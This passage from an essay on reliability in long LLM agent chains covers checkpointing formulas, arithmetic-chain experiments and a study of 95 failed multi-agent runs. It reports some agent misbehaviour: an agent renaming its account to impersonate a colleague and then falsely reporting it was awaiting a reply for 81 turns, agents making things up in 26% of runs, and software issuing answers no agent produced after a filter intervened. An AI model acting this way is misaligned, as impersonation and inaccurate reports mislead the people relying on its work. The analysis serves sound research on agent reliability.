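(n/k)(k + c)(1 − ε)⁻ᵏ.

Frequent checks cost more in checking, and infrequent ones waste more work when a segment fails. Zhao and colleagues find the lowest cost at

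k = ½(√(c² + 4c/β) − c), where β = −ln(1 − ε).

When errors are rare and checks take little compute, this is close to √(c/ε). They tested the formula on OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra with chains of 16 calculations. Each calculation multiplied the previous result by one number, added another and kept the last 16 digits. The model got 4.9% of steps wrong. By the product rule, 45% of unchecked chains should be correct, and 51 of 100 were. For this error rate, the formula gives the following numbers of model calls.

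| Steps between checks | A check costs 1 call | A check costs 4 calls | A check costs 16 calls |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 34 | 84 | 286 |
| 2 | 27 | 53 | 159 |
| 4 | 24 | 39 | 98 |
| 8 | 27 | 36 | 72 |
| 16 | 38 | 45 | 71 |

The intervals that used the fewest resources in the experiment were also 4, 8 and 16 steps. In a further test, checking every four steps failed on only one of 100 new chains, and the resources used matched the forecast. However, the resources counted for each check were partly notional, because a conventional program worked out what each segment should have produced. This is possible for arithmetic but not for most work that people would want to delegate.

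The same researchers also built chains of 16 mathematics problems in which each answer feeds into the next problem. They compared several ways of running GPT-6 Astra on 70 of these chains.

| Method | Final answer right | All 16 links right | Input tokens per chain |
|---|---|---|---|
| One call for the whole chain | 65 | 64 | 1,311 |
| One call per link, with the full history | 67 | 65 | 35,124 |
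| One call per link, with only what it needs, and a check | 70 | 70 | 3,217 |

If the first and last methods were equally good, chance would produce a gap this large about 3% of the time. Seventy successes are also compatible with a true failure rate of around 4%. The winning method gives the model less to read than the second one does and also checks its answers, so these figures don't show how much the check contributed. The single call's 64 flawless chains imply an error rate of only about 0.6% per link, which makes 16 links a short run for this model.

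On the arithmetic chains, Zhao and colleagues also found that error rates varied sharply from one state of the calculation to another. This variation hurts voting more than checking. Suppose 4% of steps have a 50% error rate and the rest have 3%, which still averages 4.9%. If the wrong calls all give the same answer, a vote on a hard step would be wrong about half the time, so at least 28% of 16-step chains would fail however many votes each step received. An agent with a perfect verifier would need an average of two attempts to get a hard step right and could then continue.

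### Errors that a fresh attempt repeats

Going back to a checkpoint helps if the next attempt is likely to turn out differently. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) examines how often this is true of real agents by tracing 95 failed runs from six multi-agent systems back to the earliest fault that led to each failure. The median fault came 18% of the way through the run. In 42% of runs the fault was a bad decision made with adequate information, and in 26% an agent had made something up.

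An agent that has gone wrong may wander or repeat itself for a long time, and the longer it does so, the earlier the fault appears as a share of the run. Early faults therefore don't necessarily show that risk declines as a task goes on.

An illustrative run from Wang and colleagues, outside the 95, shows how this happens. An agent had to ask a colleague called Alex Turner where to find some code. It renamed its own chat account "Alex Turner", sent the question to somebody else, and spent its remaining 81 turns reporting that it was waiting for a reply. A vote at each of those turns would probably have favoured waiting, which is reasonable if you believe Alex has received the message.

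In 72% of the failed runs, something in the record contradicted the error before the run ended, but no agent acted on the contradiction in 88% of those runs. Agents or tools detected a problem in 31% of runs, but no response fully removed the mistaken belief or plan. Usually the agent changed its next action but kept the belief that had caused the problem. Wang and colleagues judged that restoring the agent's earlier state would have been enough in only 35 of the 95 runs. In 56, the fault lay in the plan, the instructions or the rule for when to stop, so a restored agent would have repeated it.

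Claude, a language model, read and classified these runs, and nobody reran them with the proposed remedies. People had previously marked the decisive mistake in 88 of the runs, and Claude's choice fell within one step of theirs in 59% of them. The sample contains no successful runs, so we can't tell from it how often agents use contrary evidence and recover.

The software around the agents also failed. In one group of 58 runs, a content filter stopped the coordinating model 26 times, and in 25 of those cases the software then issued a final answer that no agent had produced. Formulas for voting and checking usually assume that this software works perfectly.

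### What a subtask passes back

Recursion offers some protection against the spread of mistaken beliefs. The recursive models of Yang and colleagues discard a subtask's working, so false starts in it can't mislead the model later the way faulty histories did in the running-total experiment.

A wrong answer still reaches the caller, without the working that might have revealed the error. The caller is like a listener who is told a conclusion but not how the speaker reached it. Wang and colleagues thought an independent judge could have caught the fault in 74% of the failed runs, but such a judge would need the evidence that the subtask had used. A system could hide the working from the caller and keep it for the judge.

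Yang and colleagues prove that a recursive model can solve problems that would otherwise need an exponentially longer text in view at once. Their result concerns memory, not error rates. The proof allows extremely deep recursion, and by the product rule every extra call adds another chance of a wrong answer.

### Going back to the source

A reader of testimony can sometimes bypass the chain. Anyone who doubts the old monk's account of Fursey can look for the written life that Bede mentions, and an editor who finds an older manuscript can stop reconstructing it from later copies. Someone who consults the original runs only the risk of misreading it once, however long the chain had become.

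Agents can often do the same with their instructions. In ten of the failed runs, a manager gave its team a garbled or substituted task, so the agents never saw the real question. One variant of Yang and colleagues' model places the original question before every subtask, which prevents this kind of loss but adds more text to read.

Agents can also check their beliefs by reopening a file, reloading a web page or looking at the chat window to see who received a message. Wang and colleagues estimated that such checks would have reached the fault in 41 of the 95 runs. Rereading takes little compute compared with 45 calls per step, and the agent only needs to know which of its beliefs it can look up, not which one is wrong.

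This works only for the parts of an answer that have an original source, such as the cost of a similar tunnel in the transit example. Even then, a model can misread a correct source. At step 10,241 of the Hanoi run, every call was given the true position of the disks, and several misread it in the same way.
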